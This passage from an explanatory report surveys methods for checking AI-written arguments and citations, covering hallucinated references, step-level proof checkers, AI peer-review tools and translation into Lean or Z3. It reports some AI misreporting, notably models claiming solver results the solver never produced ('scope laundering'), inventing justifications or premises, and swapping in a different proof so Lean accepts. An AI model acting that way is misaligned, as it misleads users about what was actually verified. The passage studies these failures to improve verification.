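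Some genuine references will always fail such a search because they contain typing errors or cite obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate from before the spread of ChatGPT as a baseline, and counted only the increase since then as hallucinated. For example, if 1.0% of references had failed in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, the estimate would be 0.4%. This method estimates how common false references are, but cannot show which unmatched references are false.

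| Archive | What it holds | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science and law | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% |

These rates are low, but the archives are large. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers added to the four archives in 2025 contain 146,932 hallucinated references, assuming that the trend up to August continued. Most of the false references sit among many real ones, so a reader can't rely on spotting a few obviously bad papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references can't be matched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half can't be matched rose by only 0.1 points.

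Existing safeguards don't catch most non-existent references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with the versions later published in journals, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there.

Studies of AI conferences found the same pattern. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and found at least one non-existent reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, usually one or two per paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that a company scanned papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, about 1% of the accepted papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each of the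 53.

The conference studies also show why a simple lookup is not enough. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference it could not match, but the researchers checked these by hand and found non-existent references in only 295. Most of the rest were false alarms caused by misread text or imperfect matching. About 5% of papers with a single unmatched reference contained a non-existent one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more.

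The opposite mistake is to trust a link because it works. Some of the NeurIPS references had a genuine identifier that led to a different paper. Ansari recorded this as the main fault in 4 of the 100 and as a secondary fault in another 29. Someone who clicks such a link finds a real paper and may not notice that its title and authors don't match the reference, so step 3 has to be separate from step 2.

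Finding a title in an index is becoming weaker evidence that the work exists. Google Scholar creates entries from the reference lists of other papers, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for works that do not exist. Their own method accepted a title as real if several papers had cited it, so it would have missed an invented reference that many authors had copied. A checker should find the work itself, since an index entry may show only that someone cited it.

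### When every citation is right

A source check covers only the claims and citations in the text, so it can't find an authority the writer left out, as models often did in *Legal Research Bench*. Hicks adds that even the strongest models sometimes concede points their client didn't need to concede, or drop strong arguments from earlier filings, while citing only real cases. Finding those faults takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

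A source check also can't find a bad inference. Suppose an AI-written report on a tutoring program argues:

1. Pupils who used the program got higher marks than pupils who did not (study A).
2. Pupils with higher marks are more likely to go to university (study B).
3. Therefore the program makes pupils more likely to go to university.

Suppose also that both studies exist and that each supports the line that cites it. Lines 1 and 2 then pass all six steps. Line 3 does not follow because, as in the AI tutor example, stronger pupils may have been more likely to sign up. It has no citation because it is the report's own conclusion, so a tool that extracts only cited claims would not examine it.

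## Checking an argument step by step with a second model

A second model, or the same model in a fresh session, checks whether each line of the argument follows from the lines before it. Unlike a source check, this covers the uncited last line of the tutoring report.

Long arguments need this kind of check because a small chance of error at each step can become a large chance of error overall. Suppose each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that all 50 are right is then 0.99^50, or about 60%.

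Real errors are rarely independent. A writer who misreads a definition in step 5 will probably misapply it in steps 12 and 30, and any step that relies on a false one may be false too. Suppose 100 arguments have 50 steps each, and 1% of the 5,000 steps are wrong. About 40 of the arguments contain an error if the 50 wrong steps fall at random, but only about five do if each mistake makes the next nine steps wrong too.

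Checkers face the same arithmetic. One that wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, independently, will flag something in about 40% of flawless 50-step arguments.

### Scores and critiques

Here is a short argument about a finite set S of whole numbers:

1. S never contains both a nonzero number and its negative.
2. Therefore all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign.
3. Therefore, if S contains a nonzero number, its members do not add up to zero.

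Line 2 does not follow, because the set {1, 2, −3} fits line 1 but has both positive and negative numbers, and they add up to zero. The bad step comes from a solution to a 2024 olympiad problem that Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use as an example in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. Line 3 is an invented continuation.

A second model can report on this argument in three ways (the scores are also invented):

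| Type of report | Output |
|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | 0.15 |
| A score for each step | Line 1: 0.98, line 2: 0.20, line 3: 0.25 |
| A written critique | "Line 2 does not follow from line 1. Consider {1, 2, −3}." |

An *outcome reward model* gives one score to the whole answer. A *process reward model* scores each step, and it learns from solutions whose steps have been labeled right or wrong. Developers use both mainly to train other models and to pick the best of several answers. Someone checking a proof or a legal memo usually needs a critique, because a low score for a step, such as 0.20, shows where to look but not what is wrong. If the critique gives a counterexample, a reader can confirm it in seconds. Critiques can also be wrong, just as GPT-5 invented justifications for bad citations in Verma's tests.

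It isn't always clear what counts as an error. Line 3 follows validly from line 2, but line 2 is false. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of AI-written olympiad solutions with a label on every step, counts any step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong. By that rule, a checker that flagged only line 2 would have missed half the errors, even though it had identified what the author needed to repair. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that the location of an error can be ambiguous even to someone who has both the correct answer and the flawed one.

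### Strict step-level verification

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, sets out a procedure for an AI agent that checks proofs written in ordinary language:

1. Split the proof into the smallest steps that make a logical claim, and mark each one "open".
2. Take the most critical open step and expand it, filling in the details but keeping the author's route and conclusion.
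3. List what the expanded step uses: statements from the proof itself, results from outside it, and routine rules such as algebra.
4. Mark the step "verified" only if the expansion is complete and each outside result has a proof or a precise source and applies to this case.
5. Mark the step "flawed" only if there is something specific to point to, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. Otherwise leave it open, or split it further.
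6. Look at each flawed step again, and reopen it if the objection turns out to be a quibble.
7. Accept the proof if every step is verified. Reject it if a flaw is confirmed, or after five rounds in a row without progress.

An agent expanding line 2 of the argument about S would have to show that two nonzero numbers in S can't have opposite signs. The expansion fails because line 1 allows S to contain both 1 and −3, though not both 3 and −3. The agent isn't allowed to substitute a different proof of the same claim, because its task is to check the argument as written.

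Sun tested the procedure on proofs from First Proof, a project that sets AI systems problems from mathematicians' own research. *First Proof* (2026) introduced ten such problems with unpublished solutions. This first batch was an informal, ungraded experiment. The organisers designed the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), as a formal benchmark. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof in the third batch, released in October 2026, could score below zero, while a blank scored zero. This scoring discourages guessing and accounts for the time experts lose reading a wrong proof.

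The test used 21 AI-written proofs, of which experts had found 11 valid and 10 invalid. The errors were ones that AI systems had made by themselves. To get credit for rejecting a proof, a checker also had to identify a faulty step. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
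| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level procedure | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Only the strict procedure rejected all ten invalid proofs. The other three methods accepted the same flawed proof, and Sun attributes this to their failure to examine the outside theorems the proof relied on.

The procedure also failed to verify three valid proofs, all because of conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two divided by numbers that the problem's wording allowed to be zero, although specialists take them to be positive. The objection would still be useful to an author, who could answer it by adding a sentence, but a journal that automatically rejected papers over it would turn away good work.

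This is a very small test. A checker that catches 80% of invalid proofs on average would catch ten out of ten about one time in nine. Reading the proofs sentence by sentence, without the lists and labels, also produced 18 correct verdicts. The results therefore favour checking in small pieces but don't show that the rest of the procedure adds accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right with a single prompt to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from online discussions of First Proof. Because that is plausible, nobody can tell from these proofs which method is best.

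### Restating the premises of each step

A checker may miss earlier assumptions if it reads one step at a time, or details if it reads everything at once. *Pseudo-formalisation* is meant to avoid both problems. A model rewrites the proof as a set of small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and reasoning in ordinary language. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. A final model call decides which objections are serious enough to report. In the argument about S, line 2 would become a module whose only premise is line 1, so the checker could see how little support line 2 has.

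Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalisation with asking the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge the original text. They ran each method eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. On the 200 solutions in *Hard2Verify*, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalisation flagged 28% fewer correct ones. Grading each original step separately, with or without the full solution beside it, gave worse results than grading the rewritten modules. Because errors in an argument may be repaired or new ones introduced unnoticed during rewriting, the researchers had a model compare the two versions and correct any differences.

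Errors in research papers were much harder to find. The researchers collected 100 mathematics papers posted to arXiv between 2023 and 2025 whose authors had later disclosed an error. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors, though pseudo-formalisation missed fewer.

They then used GPT-5.5, a stronger model, to check 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, for which referees had explained any errors. A single run of pseudo-formalisation found 66% of the 24 errors the referees had identified, with a precision of 77%. The plain method found 54%, with a precision of 76%. Thirteen of the 16 proofs were flawed, so precision would probably be lower on mostly correct work.

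### Marking olympiad proofs

A marker has to find an error and decide how much it matters. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested this on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They added errors to correct solutions that should lower the score by a particular number of marks out of seven. Two experts marked the results, and their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was 0.76.

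None of the 20 models evaluated matched this. They stayed below 0.70 when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. The best model reached 0.53 without either, because it first had to work out what a correct proof required. On GCSE papers, by contrast, the best models had agreed with examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with one another. Olympiad marking is probably harder because a proof with a gap in a fundamental step can also lose the marks for everything that depends on that step.

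The researchers also tried several ways to improve the marking. Each model marked every solution 16 times, and the researchers took either the most common mark or the marking that a reward model scored highest. They also developed MABGrader, in which a model writes a case for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and judges how fair each case is, returning more often to the promising ones.

| Marker | Most common mark | Best outcome reward model | Best process reward model | MABGrader |
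|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

(All figures are QWK with the experts' marks.)

Process reward models did little better than outcome reward models here, and neither reliably beat a simple vote. This is only weak evidence that process reward models are poor step checkers, because the four reward models tested were small and had to score someone else's marking of a proof rather than the steps in a solution. MABGrader helped every marker, but it needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, which nobody has for a new theorem or a disputed legal claim.

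### Searching whole papers for errors

Reported success rates vary widely for tools that search whole scientific papers for errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant 713 errors in machine-learning papers that each undermined a central claim. Five models could then each quote up to ten suspect passages. GPT-5 did best, and its ten passages included the planted error 39.1% of the time.

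Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built an "AI Correctness Checker", also from GPT-5. One call looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or figures that contradict the text, and a second call removes false alarms. In one paper, the checker found that a dataset described as having 30 million pairs has only about 0.3 million. The researchers examined 316 flags in 60 published papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. In a separate test, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them (its recall).

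We therefore don't know whether the checker finds 60% of the mistakes in published papers. If it does, it missed about 175 mistakes in those 60 papers, in addition to the 263 confirmed ones, but nobody has looked for them. Its precision on other papers may also differ, because it had already reported a potentially serious mistake in each of these 60.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool has the highest published detection rate. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool divides a paper into themed segments and gives the difficult ones more computing time. A separate agent examines each segment with access to the full paper, and another merges the reports and checks them with a web search. In a test on 29 real errors in equations and proofs, each of which had led to a correction or retraction, the tool found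 26 (89.7%). A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the tool runs on, found 16 (55.2%). The study doesn't report the number of false alarms on these papers. The corrections were public, so the model may have been trained on some of them.

In a trial, authors used the tool on more than 4,700 papers before submitting them to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Among those who answered a survey, 97% at STOC and 92% at ICML said they would use it again, but only 56% and 65%, respectively, said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors seem to find such a tool useful even when they must discard many of its comments. They can do this because they know their own papers well, but a judge or a student checking someone else's argument may not be able to.

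### Planted and natural errors

The gap between 39% and 90% is due more to which errors were tested than to how good the tools are. Xi and colleagues deliberately made their test harder. After a model planted an error, a fresh copy of the same model looked for it, and they discarded the errors it found. Only about 5% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote passed this and the other filters. The 39.1% is therefore a success rate on errors that a leading model had already missed once.

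Planted errors can also be too easy to find. If the text of a paper reports a speed-up of 2.25 times and someone changes the figure in the abstract to 2.5, a checker can find the error by comparing the two numbers. But a mathematician who believes a false lemma will state it the same way in the abstract, the theorem and the proof, so there is no contradiction to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers and had to start again because the models found the first set too easily.

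The second set included deletions. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that its authors were reporting every measure and every excluded participant. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing statement, because researchers who leave out unfavourable measures can make a chance result look real.

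Tests on natural errors have a different weakness, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper. When a checker flags something that isn't on the list of known errors, it may have raised a false alarm or found a mistake that everyone else missed. Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat their precision on arXiv papers as a minimum. The list is also biased towards errors that someone has been able to find. Neither kind of test measures how many errors remain in an ordinary paper after a tool has checked it.

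Scores also depend on how a test counts extra flags. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a newer benchmark of 717 issues in 200 preprints, with most of the issues taken from authors' later corrections. It measures only recall, so models lose nothing by flagging more. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper and the other models between two and seven, which gave Astra an advantage. Long output was also a burden in Litvak's study, where GPT-5.5 produced 512 comments on the ten papers while finding its 71 planted errors. Nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

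### Asking for errors instead of a review

The instructions given to a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They tested each of three models with a one-sentence request for a referee's report and with long instructions on what to check and how. Skepthical, the researchers' own tool, has separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems.

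| System | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |

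Models did not always use the tools they had. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, could download cited papers but never did in the astrophysics test, where it found 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which has to fetch the cited papers, found 46.7%. A buyer should ask which checks a product always runs, because it may not run every check it can.

Zubeldia and colleagues also examined what the systems flagged in unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, less than 10% of these flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were judged false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module made those judgments, so these two figures need an independent check. If they are roughly right, a person should check flags about mathematics most carefully.

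Older and smaller models find fewer errors, but they too find more when told what to check. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two open models conference papers with 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for a review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Their scores for unaltered papers differed little between those the conference had clearly rejected and those it had clearly accepted.

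Readers can also prefer a review that misses most of the errors. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to keep a log of claims and evidence as it reads. Human evaluators preferred its reviews to those of every rival system on three of four measures of quality, but the reviews mentioned 27% of the planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best rival.

### Repeated checks

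Using several checks helps most when they miss different errors. The models in Litvak's study did, so pooling their reports raised the number of errors found from 71 to 91, even before adding the commercial tools. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

For the newest models, the evidence on natural errors comes mostly from a few cases. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several involving OSVerify, a tool for checking proofs. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had released after an internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof. All of these cases are successes, and there are no figures for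 false alarms or missed errors.

Twelve separate rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. OSVerify, running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places. If each of the twelve rounds had had a 50% chance of catching it, independently of the others, all of them would have missed it only about once in 4,000 times. The rounds were therefore probably not independent, and twelve passes from similar checkers can provide little more assurance than one.

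## Translating an argument into formal logic

Similar AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors. A logic program checks every step of an argument by fixed rules, so the quality of the prose doesn't affect the result. But it can only check arguments written in a formal language, and almost nobody writes them that way. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish proofs in that form.

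A formal check of ordinary text therefore has two stages. First, an AI model translates the text into a formal language (*autoformalisation*). Then a program checks whether the formal argument is valid. Lean is a *proof checker*. A person or an AI model has to find the proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it. Z3 is a *constraint solver*. It takes a set of statements and searches for a situation in which all of them are true.

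In the invalid duress argument, the premises are that contracts made under duress are voidable and that this contract is voidable, and the conclusion is that this contract was made under duress. A program tests the argument by giving Z3 the two premises and the denial of the conclusion. Z3 finds a situation that fits all three, a voidable contract made without duress, so the conclusion does not follow. If no situation could fit all three, the argument would be valid.

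Z3 sometimes runs out of time without an answer, and Lean has had bugs, but the second stage is much more reliable than an AI reviewer. The main doubt is whether the formal text means the same as the prose. Even a perfect translation leaves the premises untested. The Farris argument would pass, because its conclusion follows from its false claim about *Washington*.

### A contract clause

Suppose a confidentiality agreement contains the clause "The recipient may share the information with employees who need it." Does it follow that the recipient may not share the information with contractors?

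Let E(x) mean that x is an employee, N(x) that x needs the information, C(x) that x is a contractor and S(x) that the recipient may share the information with x. Then:

- Clause: for every x, if E(x) and N(x), then S(x).
- Hypothesis: for every x, if C(x), then not S(x).

The solver first searches for a situation in which the clause is true and the hypothesis is false. In one such situation, Ana is an employee who needs the information, Ben is a contractor, and the recipient may share it with both. The clause therefore does not entail the hypothesis. The solver then searches for a situation in which the clause and the hypothesis are both true, such as one where the recipient may share the information with Ana but not with Ben. The clause therefore does not contradict the hypothesis either, so the right answer is "not stated".

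Many readers would answer that the agreement forbids sharing with contractors, since permission to tell employees suggests a ban on telling anyone else. To reach that answer, the solver needs two extra premises: that the recipient may share with nobody except employees who need the information, and that no contractor is an employee. Without the second premise, it would find a counterexample in someone who works for the recipient in both roles. Other assumptions reverse the answer:

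| Added assumptions | Can the hypothesis be true? | Can it be false? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| The recipient may share with nobody else, and no contractor is an employee | Yes | No | Entailed |
| "Employees" includes contractors, and at least one contractor needs the information | No | Yes | Contradicted |

A lawyer would look for these assumptions in the rest of the agreement, which might ban disclosure in general or define "employees" to include contractors. A tool that translates only the one clause would miss those terms.

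### Five models on contract questions

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions of this kind. The researchers started from ContractNLI, a public set of questions about 607 real confidentiality agreements. Its original labels reflect how a person would interpret each clause, so they relabelled several hundred examples using the two logical tests above. They changed 89 labels from "entailed" or "contradicted" to "not stated" and only 18 in the other direction. For example, one clause let the recipient use the information only for the purpose for which the other party had disclosed it. This doesn't entail that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state any.

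This kind of labelling is hard even for people. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the examples, and most of their disagreements were about whether a clause entailed the hypothesis or left it open. A logician settled the disagreements.

The researchers compared three main methods. In the first, the model read the clause and chose a label. In the second, it translated the clause and the hypothesis into logic and was told to run the solver and report the result. In the third, the researchers ran Z3 on the translation themselves. Always answering "not stated" would score 48%.

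| Model | Direct answer | Model reports the solver's result | Z3 actually runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

On these figures, running the solver gave worse answers than letting the model report a result. Much of the gap comes from broken code. Even after three rounds of repairs, 23.6% of DeepSeek's translations and 15.6% of Qwen's gave no usable result, which counted as an error. Claude had no such failures, but the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The breakdown of Claude's mistakes with Z3 adds up to 12% of the examples, but an accuracy of 74.5% implies mistakes on 25.5%. If the breakdown is right, Z3 scored 88% with Claude's translations, which is higher than Claude scored when it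 reported results itself.

The models often reported a result that the solver did not produce, typically answering "entailed" or "contradicted" when Z3 returned "not stated" once the researchers ran the code. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate was 28.6% without the broken translations. Some of these answers matched the correct label, so a method can score well without doing the logic it reports. A user who sees only "formally verified" can't tell whether the solver produced the answer, so a tool should run the solver as a separate program and show both the formulas and the solver's output.

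The opposite failure was rarer. In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, depending on the model, Z3 correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model missed in its own formulas. The researchers call this *implicit constraint blindness*.

Running the solver does not help if the translation contains invented premises. One contract clause required each party to return the other's materials on request. The model translating it added rules that were not in the text, about permissions and about duties that continue after the agreement ends. The solver, Z3, treats such additions as facts, so its answer can be logically valid and still wrong about the contract.

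Translation into logic made Claude more cautious. When it answered directly, it answered "entailed" when the correct answer was "not stated" on 20.3% of all examples, compared with 3.9% when Z3 ran. With DeepSeek's translations, Z3 made the opposite error on 21.5% of the examples, answering "not stated" when the clause entailed the hypothesis. Most of these models are small or old by late 2026. Stronger ones would probably write better code, but they would still have to decide which unstated assumptions a contract allows.

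Wang and colleagues suggest leaving that decision to a lawyer. A solver can find the smallest set of extra premises that would change "not stated" to a definite answer. For the clause about employees, the lawyer would decide whether the agreement forbids all other sharing and whether a contractor can be an employee. Answering these questions would take far less time than checking a full translation, but the researchers have not tested the approach with lawyers.

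### Checking one step of a proof

Formal checks of mathematics can also work on one step at a time. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) divides the solutions to 3,015 textbook exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 tasks. In each task, a model receives the facts available at one point in the solution and must prove the next claim in Lean. Such steps often depend on unstated conditions. Dividing both sides of an equation by x, for instance, is valid only if x is not zero, and Lean rejects the step unless that condition is available.

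On the full set, the best of three small models built for formal proof completed 35.4% of the steps within eight attempts. In a sample of 280 steps, general-purpose models proved many more than the small models did, but not all of them did better on the whole exercises that the steps came from:

| Model | Single steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
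| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B (built for formal proof) | 39.6% | 5.7% |

Every step in the test has a known Lean proof, so a model's failure to find one never means that the step is wrong. With the two best models, a tool that flagged every unproved step would wrongly flag about 12% of these steps. If the failures were independent, the chance of no false alarm in a correct solution with nine such steps would be 0.879^9, or about 31%. A tool should therefore report "not proved" separately from "wrong", and use "wrong" only for steps with a counterexample or a proof of the opposite.

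The models were limited to 8,192 tokens per attempt, so the scores understate what they could do with a higher limit. The low scores for whole exercises also make a failed check of a complete proof hard to interpret. The argument or its translation may be wrong, or the model may have failed to find a proof that exists.

Xie and colleagues tested only correct steps that they had already translated. AI reviewers compared each translation with the source, and people decided the doubtful cases. The results therefore don't show how often the method would catch an invalid step, or how well it works without this preparation. Checking steps separately can also mislead, because each check assumes that the earlier steps are true, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction. If step 3 contradicts the premises, Lean can prove every later step, however absurd, so a pass on step 7 means little until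 step 3 has passed too.

### When the prose and the Lean proof differ

A model asked to turn a written proof into Lean usually revises its attempt until Lean accepts it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that Lean checks whether the result proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

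In one test, GPT-6 Astra was given a deliberately bad proof to translate into Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it equals −1 while the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the theorem follows because both of these factors are nonnegative when x is at least −1. The model produced a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it, but the written proof is still wrong.

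Bastounis and colleagues then looked at OpenAI's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations can break down. According to *From Solvers to Research*, OpenAI's agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and producing and checking the Lean version took another 17. OpenAI describes the Lean files as formalizations of the results in its paper. Lean's acceptance of the files means that the theorem is proved. Bastounis and colleagues agree, but they dispute whether it also shows that the written argument is correct.

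Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result about undoing a derivative. In the paper, OpenAI bounds the first m derivatives of the resulting function using m + 4 derivatives of the original one. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires m + 5 derivatives of the original.

A hand check suggests that the written argument for m + 4 is right, given the bound the paper cites for undoing the derivative. The argument splits the function into waves with frequencies k in two dimensions. If m + 4 derivatives are bounded, the size of each wave is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies this by at most about (1 + |k|)^m, and undoing the derivative multiplies it by at most a constant times 1 + |k|. The result is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−3, and in two dimensions the sum of this over all frequencies is finite because the exponent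 is below −2. The Lean proof takes a different route that requires one more derivative, which does not weaken the theorem because the functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order.

In a second example, OpenAI's paper used one quantity to bound a term involving pressure, while the Lean version used two quantities and a different argument. Neither bound can simply replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, quotes Hansen saying the same, so the headline's "Proof Error" overstates their finding. When Reed's article appeared on 8 October, it was unclear whether OpenAI would revise the Lean version or defend it.

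Their general point is right. Checking a theorem in Lean does not check the paper that accompanies it. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another proof must either check the written argument for m + 4 or settle for the m + 5 that Lean has verified. It also matters to anyone who hopes to learn from the proof. When Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI to prove a related result about frictionless fluids, Lean verified the proof, but Scientific American reports that the AI's English explanation was barely readable.

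### Checking the translation

Before relying on a Lean proof, a reader should look for added axioms and for the word "sorry", which marks a gap that Lean allows in unfinished work. The reader then has to compare the formal theorem with the intended one. *From Solvers to Research* mentions a 2026 probability result whose Lean version covered only a special case.

A theorem can also match the official wording of a problem and still leave the main question open. The Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of the Navier-Stokes problem allows solutions in which an external force acts on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof needs such a force. Most experts had wanted to know whether the equations break down without one (Howlett, 2026, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*). Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot answer that question. A more faithful translation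 would not have helped, because the official problem already differed from the one most experts cared about.

Definitions need to be translated as carefully as the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues give an example that amounts to defining n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, where 0 counts as a natural number. No such number exists, since every natural number equals itself plus 0. But a standard Lean function for "the smallest member of a set" returns 0 when the set is empty. A model that translates the definition with this function gets n = 0, and Lean then accepts calculations with a number that does not exist.

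They generalise this into a proof that no AI can always tell whether a definition describes a real object, and therefore whether a faithful translation exists. The proof rules out a perfect translator but doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary texts. Similar reasoning shows that no program can decide every mathematical question, yet programs regularly prove useful theorems. A translator could output "I can't tell" in the hard cases.

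Practical failures are better evidence of a problem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. One could not find a single accurate formalisation in a book where Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised. Another found that the proved parts of an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. These are individual judgements from a discussion, not a systematic audit, but they show that tens of thousands of verified declarations can come with bad translations.

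One possible check is to have a model translate the Lean text back into English and compare the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that this second translation may also be unfaithful. The check therefore can't guarantee that the Lean text matches the original, but it may still reveal a changed condition or a missing case to a reader who doesn't know Lean.

### Which arguments can be formalised

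Formal logic works best when the rules are explicit and the facts are definite. Legal examples include deadlines, age limits, tax calculations and chains of exceptions. Once someone has correctly written the spacecraft statute as "A or (B and not C) or D", a computer can decide every applicant's case without leaving out an exception.

Other legal arguments depend on *open-textured* words, whose meaning the rules do not settle in advance for every case. Consider this one:

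1. A party may end the contract by giving reasonable notice.
2. The buyer gave ten days' notice.
3. Therefore the buyer was entitled to end the contract.

A solver would return "not stated", because the argument depends on an unstated premise, that ten days is reasonable. Adding that premise makes the argument valid, but whether it is true depends on the trade, the parties' earlier dealings and how courts have treated similar cases. Formalizing the argument identifies the disputed premise but doesn't settle it. "Good faith" and "undue influence" raise the same difficulty, as does an argument that one precedent is closer to the facts than another. If a model adds "ten days is reasonable" during translation and the tool then reports a valid argument, the user may never learn that the result assumes the only disputed point.

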